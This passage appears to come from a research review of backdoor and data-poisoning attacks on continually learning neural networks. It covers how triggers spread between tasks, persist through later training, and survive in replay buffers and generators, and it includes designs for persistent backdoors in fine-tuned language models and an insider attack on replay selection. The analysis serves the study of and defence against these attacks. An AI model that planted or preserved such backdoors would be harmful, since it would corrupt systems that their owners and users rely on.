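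The lowest accuracy a backdoor can cause on triggered images depends on the setting. In Domain-IL, a completely successful backdoor still leaves an accuracy of about 10%, because images of the target class are still classified correctly. EWC's 14.48% is close to that limit. In Class-IL, the target is one of 100 classes, so a completely successful backdoor would leave an accuracy of about 1%. Lower accuracy on triggered images in Class-IL therefore does not necessarily mean that the backdoor works better there.

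### Poison divided among tasks

A continual learner takes in data many times, and each delivery gives an attacker another chance. Let $p$ be the probability that the attacker manages to poison any one task, and $n$ the number of tasks. If the attempts are independent, the probability of poisoning at least one task is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Zhong and colleagues use $n = 10$ tasks, each with a probability $p = 0.3$ of being poisoned. The probability that all ten stay clean is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, so the attacker poisons at least one with a probability of 97.2%. On average, the attacker poisons $np = 3$ tasks.

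Independence is a strong assumption, because several tasks may get their data from the same supplier. Suppose each supplier has a 30% chance of being compromised, and a compromised supplier poisons everything it delivers.

| Suppliers | Tasks per supplier | Chance that at least one task is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 2 | 83% |
| 2 | 5 | 51% |
| 1 | 10 | 30% |

The expected number of poisoned tasks is three in every row. With fewer suppliers, the learner is more likely to have no poisoned tasks, but a successful attack affects more tasks at once. The probability $p$ may change over time, for example if the owner discovers one attack and checks later data more carefully.

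Zhong and colleagues compare their 97% risk with a 30% risk in conventional learning, but that comparison assumes a conventional learner gets all its data in one delivery. A network trained jointly on data from the same ten sources would face the same ten chances of poisoning. Learning in sequence does make the poison more concentrated, because six hundred poisoned images are about 1% of one task's data but only 0.1% of all ten tasks' data.

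In Domain-IL, the researchers also tried dividing the attack, poisoning 1% of the images in each of tasks 2, 5 and 8. In the four learners tested, the damage was similar to or greater than that from poisoning 5% of a single task. Each poisoned task contained 80% fewer poisoned images, but the total fell by only 40%, from 3,000 to 1,800. Poisoning little more than 1% of a single task already caused severe damage in most learners, so it is unclear how much dividing the attack contributed.

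The attack also worked when each of the three tasks contained only two of the checkerboard's six rows and the complete pattern appeared only at test time. Someone inspecting one task's data would therefore not see the whole trigger.

Domain-IL suits a divided attack because the first class has the same label in every task, so all three doses train the network to link the trigger to that label. In Class-IL, the first class has a different label in each task. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, the poisoned images had the labels 10, 40 and 70, so the parts of one trigger were linked to three different labels. This does not matter to an attacker who only wants the network to be wrong, but it could weaken an attack that needs one particular label.

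### Separate parts of the network for each task

In Task-IL, Zhong and colleagues reported results for five learners, and the backdoor spread in all of them except XdG. The other four had a separate output head for each task but shared hidden layers across tasks. A trigger learned in one task therefore cannot produce that task's labels in another, but it can distort the hidden features that every head receives. A head trained on clean images may then misclassify images that contain the trigger.

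XdG, by contrast, uses largely different hidden units for each task. If it switched off 80% of the units for each task, a hidden layer of 1,000 units would have 200 active at a time, and two tasks would share about 40 of those. A weight between two hidden layers affects both tasks only if both use the units at each end, so they would share about $40 \times 40$ of the $200 \times 200$ weights each task uses, or 4%. Most of what the network learned about the trigger in one task would then not affect another.

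XdG isolated the tasks only partly. Van de Ven and Tolias's XdG network scored 91.40% on Permuted MNIST, about six points below joint training, so some interference between tasks probably remained. If each task had a completely separate network, a design that van de Ven and colleagues describe as free of forgetting, a backdoor would have no shared weights to spread through.

But isolation does not remove a backdoor from the task where the attacker planted it. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, point out that freezing a task's part of the network can preserve its backdoor. They tested this in Class-IL on CIFAR-100, using a pre-trained vision transformer with a small "expert" for each of the ten tasks, and poisoned 5% of every task. Without a defence, the model classified 89.87% of clean images correctly, but the attack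 success rate was still 27.54%. DER++, a replay method, had a clean accuracy of 42.90% and an attack success rate of 35.80%. All four figures are averages over three runs. Because every task contained poison, the results do not measure how far a backdoor spreads from one task to another.

Isolation also offers less protection in Class-IL because the model has to choose an expert itself. Lin and colleagues argue that a trigger can influence this choice by making one expert unusually confident, so an image from a clean task could be routed to a poisoned expert. XdG avoids this in Task-IL because the task label given at test time determines which units to use.

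### Weaker effects on photographs

Zhong and colleagues also tested the attack on photographs in Class-IL. On CIFAR-10, in five tasks of two classes, they chose four learners that did relatively well: deep generative replay, experience replay, iCaRL and brain-inspired replay, a more elaborate form of generative replay. On CIFAR-100, in ten tasks of ten classes, they tested only brain-inspired replay. The backdoor still spread between tasks and a divided attack worked, but both effects were weaker than on MNIST.

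They suspect that the networks forgot the backdoor along with everything else. The learners handled photographs much worse than digits, so they may not have retained the trigger's link to the wrong label long enough for it to affect other tasks. If so, stronger learners might be more vulnerable. Guo and colleagues later found some support for the forgetting explanation on Split CIFAR-10, where an ordinary BadNets backdoor from the first task no longer fooled the network on their example picture by the third.

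When the attacker poisons the last task, forgetting is a less obvious explanation for the backdoor's failure to reach old classes, because no training follows that could erase the trigger. Another possible explanation is that a trigger relying on one task's neurons has little effect on other tasks, much as in XdG. In a separate analysis of Split CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues found that the neurons used for any two tasks overlapped by at most 6.4%.

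When an attack is measured by the accuracy it destroys, its effect can look smaller on a network that is already inaccurate. In van de Ven and colleagues' 2022 experiments, deep generative replay scored only 9.67% on Split CIFAR-100 in Class-IL, so no attack could have lowered its accuracy by more than 9.67 points. This may explain part of the weaker effect on photographs.

### What each setting permits

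The table shows what a poisoned task can do in each setting, assuming the attacker uses only labels from the current task and cannot tamper with the network. The first two rows follow from the definitions of the settings. The last two are inferences. Zhong and colleagues' results support them only in part, because the paper does not report which classes the network assigned to the triggered images.

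| | Task-IL | Domain-IL | Class-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels available in the poisoned task | The classes of that task | All the labels, which every task shares | The new classes of that task |
| Classes that compete at test time | Those of the image's own task | All the shared labels | All classes learned so far |
| Forward spread | Errors within a later task, through shared hidden layers | Later images can go to the target label | Later images can go to an old target class if it beats the newer ones |
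| Backward spread | Errors within an earlier task, through shared hidden layers | Earlier images can go to the target label | Earlier images can go to a class that did not exist when the network learned them |

A targeted backdoor spreads between tasks most easily in Domain-IL, because the tasks share the same labels. In Class-IL, someone who poisons one task can use only that task's classes as targets, and the model has to choose the target over all the other classes for the attack to work.

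Recency bias should therefore matter most in Class-IL. Suppose a network has learned all five pairs of digits and receives a picture of a 4. Without bias, it might give the 4 a logit of 5 and the 0 and 8 logits of 1 each. If bias lowers the logit for 0 by 2 and raises the logit for 8 by 2, they become −1 and 3. A trigger then has to add more than 6 to the logit for 0 to make the network answer 0, but only more than 2 to the logit for 8 to make it answer 8. Bias would thus make the attack easier if the target class was learned late and harder if it was learned early.

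Training should also favour a target class from a late task. In van de Ven and Tolias's Class-IL networks, the softmax covers all classes seen so far. Training on a poisoned image in the last task therefore raises the target's logit and lowers the logits of all the old classes when the trigger is present. Poison in the first task cannot directly train the network to lower the logits of later classes, because their outputs are not yet active.

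In Zhong and colleagues' test of generative replay, the early trigger spread better, the opposite of what recency bias would predict. This does not rule out an effect of recency bias, because the learner probably had little of it to begin with. On Permuted MNIST, generative replay in Class-IL came within about five points of joint training. In a learner with a stronger bias, the difference between forward and backward spread might shrink or even reverse.

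### Forgetting that looks like an attack

An untargeted attack succeeds when the network misclassifies triggered images, but a network that has forgotten a task misclassifies that task's images with or without the trigger. The invented figures below are for an old task with ten classes. The last column gives the share of correctly classified clean images that the network gets wrong once they carry the trigger, assuming the trigger never corrects a mistake.

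| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Triggered images wrong | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the task, no backdoor | 95% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Remembers the task, backdoor works | 95% | 10% | 90% | 89% |
| Has forgotten the task, no backdoor | 5% | 5% | 95% | 0% |

If we count only wrong answers, a forgetful network looks the most vulnerable even when it has no backdoor. The share of correct answers lost to the trigger is $(a-t)/a$, where $a$ is the accuracy on clean images and $t$ is the accuracy on the same images with the trigger. Both must be measured on the poisoned network, because poisoning can also change its accuracy on clean images. When $a$ is very low, the result depends on a handful of images and is unreliable.

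Zhong and colleagues measured clean and triggered accuracy on every task, which makes this comparison possible. They also tested triggered images on networks trained without poison, to check how much the checkerboard lowers accuracy just by covering part of the picture. Forgetting cannot explain the main result for generative replay on Permuted MNIST, because this learner classified over 90% of images correctly when it was not attacked.

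For a targeted attack, the size of the error depends on the target label. On Split MNIST in Class-IL, a network without protection against forgetting assigns nearly all old images to 8 or 9. If it divided them equally, a trigger that did nothing would appear to succeed on about half of the old images when the target label was 8, but on almost none when it was 0. Subtracting the rate at which the network assigns untriggered images to the target label corrects for this.

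Zhong and colleagues left EWC and the other regularisation methods out of Class-IL because of forgetting. EWC had scored only 25.04% there on Permuted MNIST without any attack, so an attack had little accuracy to reduce. Excluding these methods was reasonable, but it means that all six learners tested in Class-IL use replay or stored images, and only five learners were suitable for all three settings. The study cannot show what happens to a backdoor in a Class-IL learner that forgets severely, where forgetting would be most likely to erase it.

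## Whether a backdoor survives later tasks, 2023 to 2026

Evidence from 2023 was mixed on whether a network that forgets old classes also forgets an old trigger. Both depend on weights that later training changes, so the trigger could fade along with the classes. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, a trigger from the first task still ruined accuracy after nine clean tasks on scrambled digits, but its effects were weaker on CIFAR photographs.

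Whether a training step on clean data weakens a backdoor depends on the slopes of two losses. Let $L_b$ be the loss on triggered images when their label is the target label, so a low value means that the backdoor works. Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the loss on the new task. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the new task changes the backdoor's loss by roughly

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

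The dot product multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds the results. The invented figures below are for a network with two weights and a step size of 0.1.

| Slopes of the backdoor's loss | Slopes of the new task's loss | Change in the backdoor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 3 and −1 | +0.2 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 and 1 | −0.2 |

The backdoor depends only on the second weight. In the first row, the new task moves that weight in the direction that weakens the backdoor. In the second row, the new task doesn't use that weight, so the backdoor doesn't change. In the third row, the new task strengthens the backdoor even though the new data contains no trigger. The formula holds only for small steps, and the slopes change during training.

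### Three ordinary backdoors fade

Guo and colleagues planted three known kinds of backdoor in the first task of Split CIFAR-10, which has five tasks of two classes each. The first, *BadNets*, used a fixed trigger. The second used a trigger that varied from image to image. The third, a clean-label attack, added a faint trigger to training images but left their labels correct. The network, a standard 18-layer image classifier called ResNet18, learned the later tasks with LwF.

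They tracked how the network classified a picture of a dog with a trigger in the corner, using heat maps to show which regions most influenced the result. After the first task, the trigger had the most influence and the network classified the picture as "cat". After two or three more tasks, the dog's face had the most influence and the network classified it as "dog". With deep generative replay instead of LwF, the clean-label attack stopped working on this picture at the second task, *BadNets* at the third and the varying trigger at the fourth.

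The success rates fell more gradually than the heat maps suggest. Under LwF, the three attacks averaged 75%, 74% and 73% over the five tasks. If an attack with a 75% average succeeded on nearly all triggered images right after the first task, it averaged about 69% over the other four. These averages show a partial loss of effectiveness, although Guo and colleagues concluded that existing backdoors are ineffective in continual learning.

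The conclusion also fits poorly with the 2023 results on scrambled digits. But Zhong and colleagues counted any wrong answer, while Guo and colleagues counted only the target label. A fading backdoor can keep causing errors after it stops producing the target label.

### Neurons that later tasks leave alone

Guo and colleagues measured how far a network's weights move during later tasks to find out what might make a backdoor last. They trained a ResNet18 on the first task of Split CIFAR-10. They then used Fisher information, as EWC does, to pick the 200 neurons that mattered most for that task, and picked another 200 at random. Finally, they trained the network on four more tasks with A-GEM, which uses stored images to block harmful weight changes.

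The weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random neurons by 0.36, about seven times as much. The gap widened with each task. An appendix to the paper gives averages of 0.30 for the important neurons and 0.90 for the random ones, only three times as much, in what appears to be the same comparison. The figures may differ because the network in the appendix contained a backdoor.

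Guo and colleagues attribute this stability to the small overlap, at most 6.4%, between the neurons that any two tasks use. This is the case in the second row of the table above, where the new task has almost no slope for the weights that the old task needs.

They tested the idea directly by planting the same backdoor in either the important neurons or the random ones, in 20 runs with different random seeds. With the important neurons, the backdoor's loss stayed low through all five tasks. With the random neurons, it rose sharply from the second task on. This is stronger evidence than the weight measurements, because only the location of the backdoor differed.

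How much the weights change also depends on the learner. In a smaller network on Split MNIST, the average change from one task to the next was 3.93 with EWC and 9.52 with A-GEM, which does not directly penalize weight changes. EWC most strongly penalizes changes to weights with high Fisher values, including any that a backdoor depends on. This fits Umer and colleagues' untested prediction that EWC would protect a backdoor.

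### A backdoor built to last

Guo and colleagues based two attacks on this finding. In the "blind" one, the attacker never needs to see the data, and instead tampers with the code that calculates the training loss, for example in a public repository that developers copy. The altered code adds triggers to some images and changes the loss in every task. We can learn little about forgetting from this attack's success, because the altered code is present throughout the sequence and can keep renewing the backdoor.

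The "latent" attack is a better test of whether a backdoor survives, because the attacker controls the training of only one task and all later tasks use clean data and untampered code. In principle, it works by making the response to the trigger depend on the neurons that matter most for the poisoned task. Training on later tasks changes these neurons little, and a learner that protects old knowledge changes them even less.

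They ran the latent attack on six learners, three datasets and two networks, with 5% of the first task poisoned. The success rate was 90% or more after rounding in 26 of the 36 combinations, and the lowest was 82.02%. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on Split CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Learner | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, latent attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
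| Synaptic intelligence | 81 | 80 | 90 |
| EWC | 86 | 82 | 90 |
| XdG | 86 | 78 | 82 |
| LwF | 88 | 83 | 90 |
| Deep generative replay | 64 | 63 | 89 |
| A-GEM | 91 | 88 | 93 |

The attack lasted about equally well in regularisation and replay learners, averaging 90.6% and 90.7% with the smaller of the two networks. But Guo and colleagues tied the trigger to a larger share of the important neurons in the replay learners, to compensate for those learners' weights changing more, so the similar averages don't show that the type of learner makes no difference.

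Clean accuracy usually fell by a few points, sometimes more. On Split MNIST, an easy test, EWC's accuracy with the smaller network dropped from about 100% to 91%. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice the drop.

The attack also worked with other triggers. Guo and colleagues photographed 200 scenes containing an orange ball, and the attack succeeded on 86% of them with LwF and 82% with deep generative replay. In a language test, they added the name of a baseball player to messages about ice hockey to make a network classify them as baseball. The success rate averaged 93.4% over ten tasks and was lowest, at 85%, in the last.

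In further tests on MNIST, the attack began at different points in the task sequence. Its success rate fell slowly regardless of when it began, by less than 1.4 points per task with EWC on Permuted MNIST and by 0.8 points with A-GEM. At 1.4 points per task, a backdoor planted in the first of ten tasks would lose about 13 points by the end. No sequence had more than ten tasks, so it is unclear how well such a backdoor would survive fifty.

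Deep generative replay may be an exception to the idea that forgetting erases backdoors. With the smaller network on Split CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy after the attack was 52%, close to guessing between two classes, but the attack success rate was 94%. The backdoor may have survived while the network forgot nearly everything else. The published results also don't rule out that the network gave the target label to most images, with or without a trigger.

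### Most likely a test of Task-IL

Guo and colleagues describe their setting only as "task-based" continual learning, and the appendix listing their experiments doesn't name one of the three settings. Their clean accuracies suggest Task-IL. EWC scored about 100% on Split MNIST in their experiments, and in van de Ven and Tolias's 2019 comparison it came close to that only in Task-IL. Guo and colleagues also based their code on code by van de Ven and colleagues and included XdG, a method that needs the task's identity.

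Some of the examples don't fit Task-IL. In the test with the orange ball, the trigger was supposed to make the network classify birds, cars and dogs as cats. Only one of those three classes could share a two-class task with cats, so a Task-IL network could not have classified the other two as cats. Either the network chose among more classes in this test, or the description is imprecise. Task-IL is still the best reading of the main results.

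Task-IL protects a backdoor from much of the effect of later tasks. If each task has its own output head, later training never changes the first task's output weights. The trigger also only has to raise the target's logit above that of one other class. In Class-IL, the target's logit keeps falling, and the trigger has to raise it above the logits of every later class.

Later training can also reach the hidden neurons of an old task more easily in Class-IL. Suppose hidden neuron $k$ has output $h_k$ and is connected to the logit of class $i$ by the weight $w_{ik}$. The slope of the loss with respect to that output is

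$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k} = \sum_i \left(q_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y]\right) w_{ik}$$

The sum covers only the new task's classes in Task-IL, but it also includes the old classes in Class-IL. For example, suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 to the logit for the digit 0 and no connection to the logits for 1, 2 and 3. The network has learned 0 and 1 and is now given its first picture of a 2. As in the earlier example, it assigns a 61% probability to the picture being a 0. In Class-IL, the slope for this neuron is $0.61 \times 2 = 1.22$, so training makes the neuron respond less to such pictures. In Task-IL, the slope is zero because the sum covers only 2 and 3.

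This applies only if the neuron is active on the new images. Neurons in most image networks output exactly zero when their input is negative, and training then does not change their weights. A neuron that responded only to the trigger could therefore survive in Class-IL as well, although the target's logit would still fall for other reasons. The neurons in Guo and colleagues' attack respond to ordinary images of the first task, so new images with some of the same features would activate them too.

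### Persistence in Class-IL

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) challenged the assumption behind these results. It argues that the most advanced earlier attack relied on task-critical neurons staying stable, but that these neurons do not stay stable in Class-IL. According to the paper, Class-IL networks instead preserve knowledge in "shallow, structurally invariant subspaces".

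Shallow layers are the ones closest to the input, which detect simple features such as edges and textures. An invariant subspace is a combination of features or weights that stays the same while its individual parts change. For example, suppose the trigger sends a signal of 1 along each of two connections to a neuron, with weights of 2 and 1. If later training changes these weights to 1 and 2, both have moved, but the neuron's response to the trigger is still 3. Measuring each weight separately would make the backdoor seem unstable even though its effect on the neuron is the same.

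This distinction may reconcile the paper with an observation by Guo and colleagues. In five of their six learners on Split MNIST, the earlier layers changed more between tasks than the last layer did, which would seem to make a backdoor in the shallow layers less likely to survive. However, the two studies measured different things, probably in different settings.

In the paper's attack, PBTO, the attacker trains a stand-in model on a sequence of other tasks to see how its weights develop, then designs a trigger that works at every stage of that development and acts mainly on the shallow layers. After that, the attacker needs only a small number of manipulated examples in the early training data. The attacker in Guo and colleagues' work had much more power, controlling either the loss code or the whole training of one task.

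According to the paper's abstract, PBTO kept a high final success rate on all benchmarks, while the success of representative earlier attacks "degrade[d] substantially". If the detailed results confirm this, they support the idea that Class-IL tends to erase ordinary backdoors but can preserve one designed for it. The abstract gives no success rates and doesn't name the benchmarks, learners or competing attacks, so it doesn't show how large the difference was or whether the earlier attacks faded more under learners that forget more.

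The paper calls PBTO the first persistent and targeted backdoor attack in Class-IL. The dormant backdoor of Jiang and colleagues came earlier, but its attacker could not choose the target label. The attack in *Backdoor Attack in Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (2024) is a stronger candidate for the first, because it was targeted and its trigger was meant to keep working while the learner trained on new clean data.

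### Adversarial examples after an update

Adversarial examples, like backdoors, work only as long as the network keeps responding to them in the same way. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how long adversarial examples keep working.

Liu and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and always chose the target class from the first task. The attacker had the model from the first task and a list of all the classes it would ever learn, but no access to the training data or to the later training. The attacker had to find one fixed change that would work on any image and on every later version of the model. With most existing methods, the success rate dropped sharply after 30 classes were added. Liu and colleagues explain that new classes shift the network's representation of the old ones,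 so the change no longer has the right direction or size.

Their method, SAE, uses CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, to make the altered image resemble the target class in a more general way. The table compares it with MIFGSM, an older method that relies on the first model's gradients. The figures are percentages for CIFAR-100, and the last two columns give average success over ten target classes.

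| Learner | Protection against forgetting | Clean accuracy | MIFGSM | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetune | None | 26.23 | 7.29 | 9.38 |
| Replay | Stored images | 58.38 | 13.41 | 37.56 |
| iCaRL | Exemplars and distillation | 62.85 | 17.94 | 36.49 |
| BiC | Correction of new logits | 60.39 | 18.95 | 53.14 |
| WA | Weight alignment | 65.54 | 16.51 | 63.51 |
| DER | Added network parts | 70.90 | 36.85 | 63.07 |
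| PodNet | Distillation | 55.65 | 44.17 | 85.30 |

The learner with no protection against forgetting forgot the most and was the hardest to attack with either method. Every remedy for forgetting made the attacks persist better, since an attack that makes the network predict an old class works only if the network still remembers that class.

The attacks worked best on PodNet even though it was less accurate than every other protected learner in the table, so clean accuracy does not explain all of the differences. PodNet trains the new network to stay close to the old one, and Liu and colleagues expected distillation to preserve the slopes an attacker can compute from the first model. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, SAE again did best against PodNet, with 83.89%, and worst against the unprotected learner, with 6.04%.

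Correcting the bias towards new classes should help any attack whose target is an old class, and the results fit this. SAE's success rate was 37.56% with plain replay, 53.14% with BiC and 63.51% with weight alignment. Replay also had the lowest of the three scores on ImageNet-100. BiC and weight alignment also use distillation, so the bias correction may not explain the whole increase.

Liu and colleagues report that SAE outperformed the average of six competing attacks by 31.28 points, but several of those attacks hardly worked. Its advantage over the best competitor on each dataset was smaller, at 17.58 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.87 on ImageNet-100.

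These results come from Class-IL and, unlike the backdoor studies so far, cover learners that forget very different amounts. But they are only indirect evidence about backdoors, because the learned link between a trigger and its target label might fade while the learner still recognizes the target class, or it might last in neurons that new images never activate.

### Models that users fine-tune

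The provider of a pre-trained model can design a backdoor to survive the user's later training. *Flatness aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) does this by treating the attack as continual learning with two tasks. The first task plants the backdoor. The second continues training with methods that reduce forgetting, which makes ordinary fine-tuning less likely to remove the backdoor. The attack also looks for a flat region, where the backdoor's loss changes little when the weights change.

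Language models face the same risk when users fine-tune them repeatedly. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, assumed an attacker who can act only before the model's release. In one test, clean fine-tuning on a sentiment task reduced the success rate of a plain backdoor from 100% to 70%. A backdoor whose gradients were more closely aligned with those of the clean task stayed at 100%. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity was 0.20 for the plain backdoor and 0.60 for the other. The third row of the table at the start describes this effect, but the formula for a single step cannot explain why the plain backdoor faded, because its similarity was also positive. Cui and colleagues argue that methods against forgetting help backdoors persist as long as the model stays good at the task under attack. Their setting differs from Class-IL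 because the prompt usually makes the task clear and a language model uses the same vocabulary before and after fine-tuning, so the attacker's chosen response does not have to compete with a growing list of new classes.

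## What carries a backdoor forward: stored examples, generators and prompts

A backdoor can survive because later training leaves its weights alone, as with the stable neurons that Guo and colleagues studied. It can also survive because the learner keeps and reuses some form of the poison, which may be in a stored image, in a generator that has learned to draw the trigger, or in the prompts, the small vectors that steer a frozen network.

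### Generators that draw the trigger

In deep generative replay, the generator imitates whatever it trains on, including poisoned images. Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first task of Split MNIST, which contains only 0s and 1s, and examined the images replayed during the third task. The checkerboard trigger also appeared on replayed 2s and 3s, although the second task, which introduced those digits, was clean.

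The generator was a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from that list. During the second task it trained on real 2s and 3s along with 0s and 1s it had generated, some of which had the checkerboard. If it stored the checkerboard separately from the digit's shape, it could add the checkerboard to a 2. Zhong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

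The effect on the new classifier depends on how its older copy labels such an image. If the backdoor works in that copy, it labels the triggered 2 as a 0, and the new classifier learns to do the same, even though the attacker never had a picture of a 2. If the copy labels the image correctly, the new classifier learns to ignore the trigger. Zhong and colleagues do not report these labels or how often the trigger appeared, so their pictures show that the generator kept the poison but not how much this strengthened the backdoor.

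As a rough example, suppose poisoned images make up 5% of the first task, and that during the fifth task each of the four earlier tasks contributes one fifth of the loss through replay. If the trigger stays only on 5% of the images replayed from the first task, triggered images account for 1% of the loss. If it spreads to 5% of the images replayed from each of the four earlier tasks, they account for 4%, close to the 5% in the first task, when the attacker planted the backdoor.

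Generators do not copy every pattern. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by Kang and colleagues that relies on a pattern the generator fails to reproduce. The classifier learns to use the pattern, then forgets more of the old task when replayed images lack it. Replay would not reinforce a backdoor trigger that the generator missed.

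### Poisoned images in the memory buffer

Learners that store real images keep only a few per class, so the poison may not be among them. Suppose a class has 500 training images, 5 of them poisoned, and the learner keeps 20 at random. The chance that it keeps at least one poisoned image is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{495}{20}}{\binom{500}{20}} \approx 18.5\%$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose 20 images from the 495 clean ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 20 from all 500. With 25 poisoned images instead of 5, the chance of choosing at least one poisoned image rises to 65%.

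The chance is higher early in the sequence if the buffer has a fixed total size. The table follows a class from the first task of CIFAR-100, with ten classes per task and a buffer of 2,000 images. The learner discards images at random to make room for new classes.

| After task | Images kept per class | Chance that at least one is poisoned | Average number poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 92% | 2 |
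| 2 | 100 | 67% | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | 34% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.5% | 0.2 |

In most runs, then, the learner replays some poison during the early tasks and has lost all of it by the end. But if one poisoned image survives, it makes up 5% of the class's 20 stored images, whereas poison made up only 1% of the original data. Random selection leaves the average share of poison unchanged, but the share varies more between runs when the buffer is small.

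Some learners instead keep the images whose internal features are closest to the class average. Suppose each image has one feature, the 495 clean images have values between −1 and 1 with an average of 0, and the 5 poisoned images have a value of 10. The class average is 0.1, and the 20 images nearest to it are all clean, so the chance of storing poison falls from 18.5% to zero. But if the network has learned to treat the trigger as a perfect sign of the class, the poisoned images may lie at the average, and all 5 could enter the buffer and make up a quarter of it.

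In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, poisoned images produced activations in the network that were distinct from those of clean images, which suggests that selecting images near the average would have left out most of the poisoned ones. Clean-label poison is harder to exclude this way because its images belong to the class they are labelled as. Methods that match the average of the whole stored set, rather than selecting each image separately, may also include an unusual image that balances the others.

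iCaRL is exposed in a second way because it also classifies new images by comparing them with the average of the exemplars. One poisoned exemplar with a value of 10 among 19 with a value of 0 moves that average to 0.5 without any further training. Zhong and colleagues attacked iCaRL and other learners with stored images, but they did not count how many poisoned images entered the buffers, so the calculations above remain untested.

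### Six exemplar-based learners compared

In *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-box Poison Attacks?*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2025, Perla, Hossain and colleagues compared exemplar-based learners under a different kind of poisoning, which used adversarial examples. The attacker could not see inside the learner, so it computed the changes to the images on substitute networks.

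The learners trained on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. The table averages the published results over 20 combinations of five attack methods and four substitute networks, which were trained on a different image collection. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on a task from its first test to its last, in percentage points. DER, MEMO and FOSTER add parts to the network for new tasks, and FOSTER then compresses the result.

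| Learner | Forgetting | Adversarial images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 9.0 | 54% |
| DER | 7.7 | 48% |
| MEMO | 7.0 | 48% |
| iCaRL | 2.7 | 53% |
| FOSTER | 0.8 | 51% |
| Weight alignment (WA) | −3.0 | 23% |

Weight alignment did best on both measures, but the last column counts every wrong answer, including mistakes the learner would have made on clean images. The forgetting figures also need a comparison with clean training, because replay learners forget even without an attack. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how well each learner performs without an attack.

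In Liu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, weight alignment was among the most vulnerable learners, probably because it helps old classes compete with new ones and the attack's target was an old class. Perla and colleagues counted any wrong class as a success, so keeping old classes competitive did not help the attacker in the same way. Neither study planted a trigger during training, so they don't show which exemplar-based learner best preserves a backdoor.

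### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network's internal features directly. It pulls together the features of related images, such as two pictures of cats, and pushes apart those of unrelated images. In continual learning, the learner can use this method on new and stored images together, often with a distillation term that penalizes changes to the old features.

Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, argue that this makes backdoors last longer. Suppose the buffer contains a picture of a truck that carries a trigger and is labelled "cat". Each time the learner replays the picture, training pulls its features towards those of real cats. The trigger then changes the features as well as the output layer, and distillation preserves the change. They conclude that replay strengthens backdoors more in contrastive learners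 than in others, and that a backdoor could survive even if the owner replaced the output layer.

The mechanism is plausible, but the paper contains no experiments, so its risk ratings, from "moderate" to "very high", and its claims about replay are judgements. The text also contains what looks like a leftover instruction to a writing tool, a sign of poor editing. A proper test would train a contrastive learner and an ordinary one on the same poisoned images with the same buffer, then compare the attack success rate after each task.

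### An attack on the choice of replayed images

An attacker can also exploit replay without adding any poison. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) describes an attack by an insider who controls only the program that picks which stored images to replay. The insider cannot change the images, their labels or the network's weights. The program still replays the usual number of images and keeps the mix of classes close to normal so that its logs look ordinary, but within those limits it picks the images expected to cause the most forgetting.

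Amnesia makes the learner less accurate on ordinary images, whether or not an attacker has altered them. It is not a backdoor, because it has no trigger and no target label. The table gives final accuracy in percent, first without the attack and then with the less conspicuous of its two versions. CORe50 contains 50 classes of everyday objects. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs, and the tests used 100 of its classes.

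| Learner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 50.4 → 29.3 | 35.2 → 20.3 | 55.4 → 32.5 | 17.0 → 8.2 |
| SCR | 59.6 → 31.1 | 33.5 → 21.5 | 52.9 → 28.5 | 22.5 → 11.4 |
| DER++ | 64.0 → 33.1 | 33.1 → 18.7 | 61.7 → 30.1 | 21.8 → 10.2 |
| ER-ACE | 65.2 → 34.2 | 44.2 → 23.3 | 68.7 → 36.0 | 23.5 → 13.1 |

The learners lost between 36% and 53% of their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network that remembered only the last of the five tasks would score at most 20%, so the attack removed much of the benefit of replay. SCR, which uses a contrastive loss, did not consistently lose more than the others. This result provides little evidence about Alfous and Kuniyilh's argument, which concerns backdoors, but it does not suggest that contrastive learners depend on replay in an unusually dangerous way.

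The losses are surprisingly large given how little the mix of classes changed. The buffer held 500 images, and the learner replayed 50 at a time. For experience replay on CIFAR-10, 95% of batches deviated by no more than about 5% of the permitted amount. Once the buffer holds all ten classes equally, that means swapping about one of the 50 replayed images for an image of another class. The attack also chooses which images to replay within each class, and this choice may have caused much of the loss.

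An insider of this kind might also preserve a backdoor by replaying poisoned images more often than other images, but Sharshar and colleagues did not test that. Their attack requires a buffer, so it does not apply to learners that store no images.

### Prompts that keep poison from one supplier

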